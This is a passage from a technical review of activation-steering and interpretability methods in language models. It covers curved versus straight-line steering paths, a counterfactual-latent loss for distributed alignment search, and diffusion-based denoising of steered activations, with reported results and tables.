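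Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions like "What is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They reduced the layer-28 activations to 64 principal components, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced activations with 50 successive points along either the curve or a straight line.

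To judge the outputs, they fitted a second curve to the model's natural answer distributions and measured how far each steered distribution p was from the nearest point q on it:

d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This equals zero when the distributions match. The table shows the distance accumulated along each path.

| Task | Straight line | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
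| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On the curved path, probability moved through the days in order, while on the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days. Sometimes on the straight line, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer.

Both paths start and end at the same averages and differ only in between. The choice of path therefore affects partial steering and sweeps that interpolate between two activations, but not a complete swap from Tuesday to Friday.

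Wurgaft and colleagues also did the reverse and searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve. The paths they found resembled the activation curve more than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages. This suggests that natural outputs tend to come from natural activations on these tasks. But they searched only the first 32 principal components, where natural activations vary most, so they would have missed any hidden pathways in other directions.

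Curvature can also distort a predicted distribution even when its mean is correct. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's predicted distribution from a mean of 300 towards 500 while trying to keep the standard deviation at 100. Steering in a straight line reached the right mean but made the distribution too wide, while steering along the natural curve kept it close to the intended shape.

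A more general way to find such paths is to make distance depend on how common the activations are. In the version that Wurgaft and colleagues propose, a small step dh has the length

‖dh‖ / √(aρ(h) + b)

where ρ(h) is the density of natural activations around h, and a and b are positive constants. If the expression under the root is 1 on the circle and 0.01 in the empty middle, a step through the middle counts as ten times as long. Going halfway round a circle is only 1.57 times as far as crossing it, so the shortest path now follows the circle.

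Fitting a curve through averages requires labelled examples and a known order, which are easy to obtain for weekdays but not for sycophancy or refusal. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learn the geometry without labelled averages or a prescribed order. Their method reached the intended answer on all four arithmetic tasks in their benchmark, but they report more natural paths than the baselines only for tasks with fewer possible answers.

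In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested broader behaviours. They converted activations into coordinates that include products of the original coordinates, so a straight line in the new coordinates becomes a curve in the original ones. After steering, they mapped the result approximately back and added the part of the original activation that the conversion couldn't reproduce. This keeps details of the prompt, but the restored part may not match the steered part.

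Their results were mixed. On Llama-3.2-1B, curved steering raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight-line steering. But it raised rudeness by 26 points out of 100, compared with 86 for straight-line steering, and humour by 28, compared with 55. On Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering did better on all four multiple-choice behaviours and two of the four writing traits, and tied on a third.

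A stronger effect on behaviour doesn't show that the activations were more natural. Raval and colleagues found that curved steering stayed closer to the data in tests on artificial data with known curvature. But in the language-model tests, equal strengths in the two coordinate systems don't necessarily move an activation equally far, so part of the behavioural difference may come from perturbation size.

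### Training with a closeness penalty

The training objective for an intervention such as DAS can include closeness to natural activations. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which compares each altered activation with natural ones that already have the intended values.

Suppose the hypothesis is that an activation holds a city and a language. The target prompt is an English sentence about Rome, and the source prompt is an Italian sentence about Paris. Swapping only the city should produce an activation for English and Paris. The researcher therefore collects m natural activations from English sentences about Paris and averages them:

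h_CL = (1/m) Σᵢ hᵢ

The loss for the altered activation ĥ is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ · h_CL)/(‖ĥ‖ ‖h_CL‖)

The first term of the CL loss penalises distance from the average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises L_DAS + εL_CL, where L_DAS penalises failing to produce the intended answer and ε sets the weight of the CL loss. At a distance of 10, the first term equals 50, while the second always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance term therefore dominates when activations are long, unless the researcher rescales them.

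The average keeps the information about English and Paris but loses the details that differ between the sentences. The loss function therefore penalises ordinary variation as well as unnatural changes. The average may itself be unnatural. The method also needs natural examples of every intended combination, labelled according to the hypothesis the researcher is testing.

Grant and colleagues added the CL loss to Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. With small values of ε, the swaps were at least as accurate as before, and the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) between altered and natural activations fell. The original training had therefore produced a solution that diverged more from natural activations than the task required.

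They then modify the loss to apply only to the parts of the activation that hold the variables. For each variable, they compare W⁻¹DWĥ with W⁻¹DWh_CL, using the DAS matrices W and D, and add up the losses. They hold the second vector, the target, fixed during each update, so training moves the altered activation towards it. The loss doesn't constrain the remaining coordinates, so they can keep other details.

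They tested this version on artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. One meaningful coordinate took two values and the other took five, which gave ten classes. After training a small network to recognise the classes, they trained DAS with either the usual behavioural loss or the modified CL loss alone. EMD along the meaningful coordinates was 0.032 with the behavioural loss and 0.007 with the CL loss. The swaps were about equally accurate on classes left out of training, at 99.7% and 99.9%.

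The CL version learned these swaps without using the network's output, so its training couldn't reward a direction merely for changing the answer. Such rewards are one reason DAS finds hidden pathways.

The CL loss also made swaps more accurate on classes they weren't trained on. Grant and colleagues tested this by dividing the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, training on one and testing on the other. A lower EMD in training predicted higher accuracy on the test group (R² = 0.73), though part of this correlation may come from other differences between the two losses.

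Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers, where a hidden pathway has its effect.

### Denoising with a model of natural activations

Luo and colleagues use a diffusion model, which learns a distribution by learning to remove noise from samples. They trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. They first standardise each activation, so that every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The training then mixes the standardised activation z₀ with random noise n:

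z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tn

The noised activation equals the original activation z₀ at t = 0 and pure noise n at t = 1. The model learns to predict n − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Starting from pure noise and repeatedly taking small steps in the opposite direction produces a new activation.

To correct a steered activation h + αv, Luo and colleagues standardise it, mix it with noise at t = 0.5, remove the noise in 20 steps and undo the standardisation. They aim to keep the concept but replace details that don't fit the learned distribution.

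They first checked activations generated from pure noise by measuring their Fréchet distance from real ones. The table also gives the distance between two sets of real activations and the distance for SAE reconstructions.

| Llama model | Real activations | Diffusion model | SAE reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| 8 billion parameters | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

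The diffusion model came closer to the real distribution than the SAE in both cases, although the SAE started from real activations. The improvement was small for the larger Llama. Fréchet distance also would not distinguish real activations from random ones with the same mean and covariance, even though those random activations had no plateaus in GPT-2.

A more demanding test measures how well the language model predicts text from the corrected activations. Luo and colleagues added noise to unsteered activations at t = 0.5, removed it, and put the results back into the 8-billion-parameter Llama at every ordinary token of 2,048 passages. This raised the next-token prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. If the loss uses natural logarithms, these increases lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 5% and 18%. The corrected activations therefore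 kept most of the information the model uses to predict the next token.

Denoising also improved steering. Luo and colleagues steered the larger Llama with 500 SAE features and used another language model to score how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Denoising could improve fluency merely by weakening the edit, so they compared the two scores over a range of strengths. The text was generally more fluent with denoising at the same concept score. They found the same pattern when they steered the model to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For the evil persona, denoising allowed a strength of 3 instead of 2 at the same fluency score.

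For positive sentiment, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. Luo and colleagues report that steering often needs vectors of about this length. The correction also worked better with larger diffusion models, so some of the remaining damage may come from errors in the learned distribution.

### Choosing the noise level

The amount of noise introduces a second trade-off. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model repair more unnatural details, but leaves it with less information about the edit and the prompt.

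An idealised case shows which edits survive. Suppose natural activations follow a normal distribution and have standard deviation σ along some principal axis after standardisation. If the diffusion model has learned this distribution exactly, the average share of an edit along that axis that remains after denoising is

(1 − t)σ / √((1 − t)²σ² + t²)

| Natural standard deviation | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.8 |
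|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 97% | 71% | 24% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

In this case, denoising works like a gradual version of projection onto principal components. It keeps edits along axes with large natural variation and removes most of an edit along axes with little. It also shrinks the information in the original activation by the same proportion along each axis, so it can remove a subtle detail of the prompt together with an unnatural part of the edit.

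The result isn't necessarily natural, either. An edit of 10 standard deviations along an axis with σ = 1 is still about 7 standard deviations long after denoising at t = 0.5. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and a trained diffusion model can correct some large deviations better than this example suggests. But even with noise added, a strongly steered activation may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may then correct it unreliably.

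Luo and colleagues used t = 0.5 in all their steering experiments, so their results don't show which noise level is best. A sweep over t and steering strength could find combinations that keep the concept with the least damage. It would help to report how much of the original edit remains, since a corrected vector at strength 3 may change the activation less than an uncorrected one at strength 2.

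### Context and mechanism

With t = 1, the correction would replace every edited activation with a random sample from the learned distribution. If the diffusion model were perfect, each sample would be natural but unrelated to the edit or the prompt, so closeness to natural activations can't be the only measure of a correction.

The diffusion model corrects each token's activation separately and receives no other information about the prompt, so it can't check whether the result agrees with the activations at other positions. Suppose a researcher edits an activation in the Colosseum sentence to represent Paris. Even if the corrected activation is natural for a sentence about Paris, the activations at earlier positions still represent the Colosseum. A correction that used the whole prompt might detect this conflict, but it could resolve it by undoing the edit and restoring Rome.

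Steered text can be fluent without answering the prompt. In one example, Luo and colleagues asked Llama to solve a cubic equation while steering it towards a feature for proper nouns and significant dates. Without correction, Llama wrote a long list of lettered answer options. The corrected output described someone who had published a "supercomputer equation" in 1983. It expressed the feature better and read more naturally, but it didn't solve the equation.

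Fluency also does not show which mechanism produced the steered behaviour. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than edits that succeeded through the right one. A correction that mainly removes large deviations could therefore weaken genuine edits and leave some misleading ones intact. Researchers could test this by applying the correction to models with planted pathways and measuring how many successful edits still depend on those pathways.

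In an unmodified model, it helps to run the intervention with and without the correction. If the effect remains after the correction, it doesn't depend on the unnatural parts that were removed, though it may depend on others that remain. If the effect disappears, either it relied on an unnatural state or the correction erased the edit. Measuring how much of the edit survives helps to tell which happened. Applying the same correction to a full patch from a natural run also helps, because the patch should keep most of its effect if the correction preserves the relevant information.
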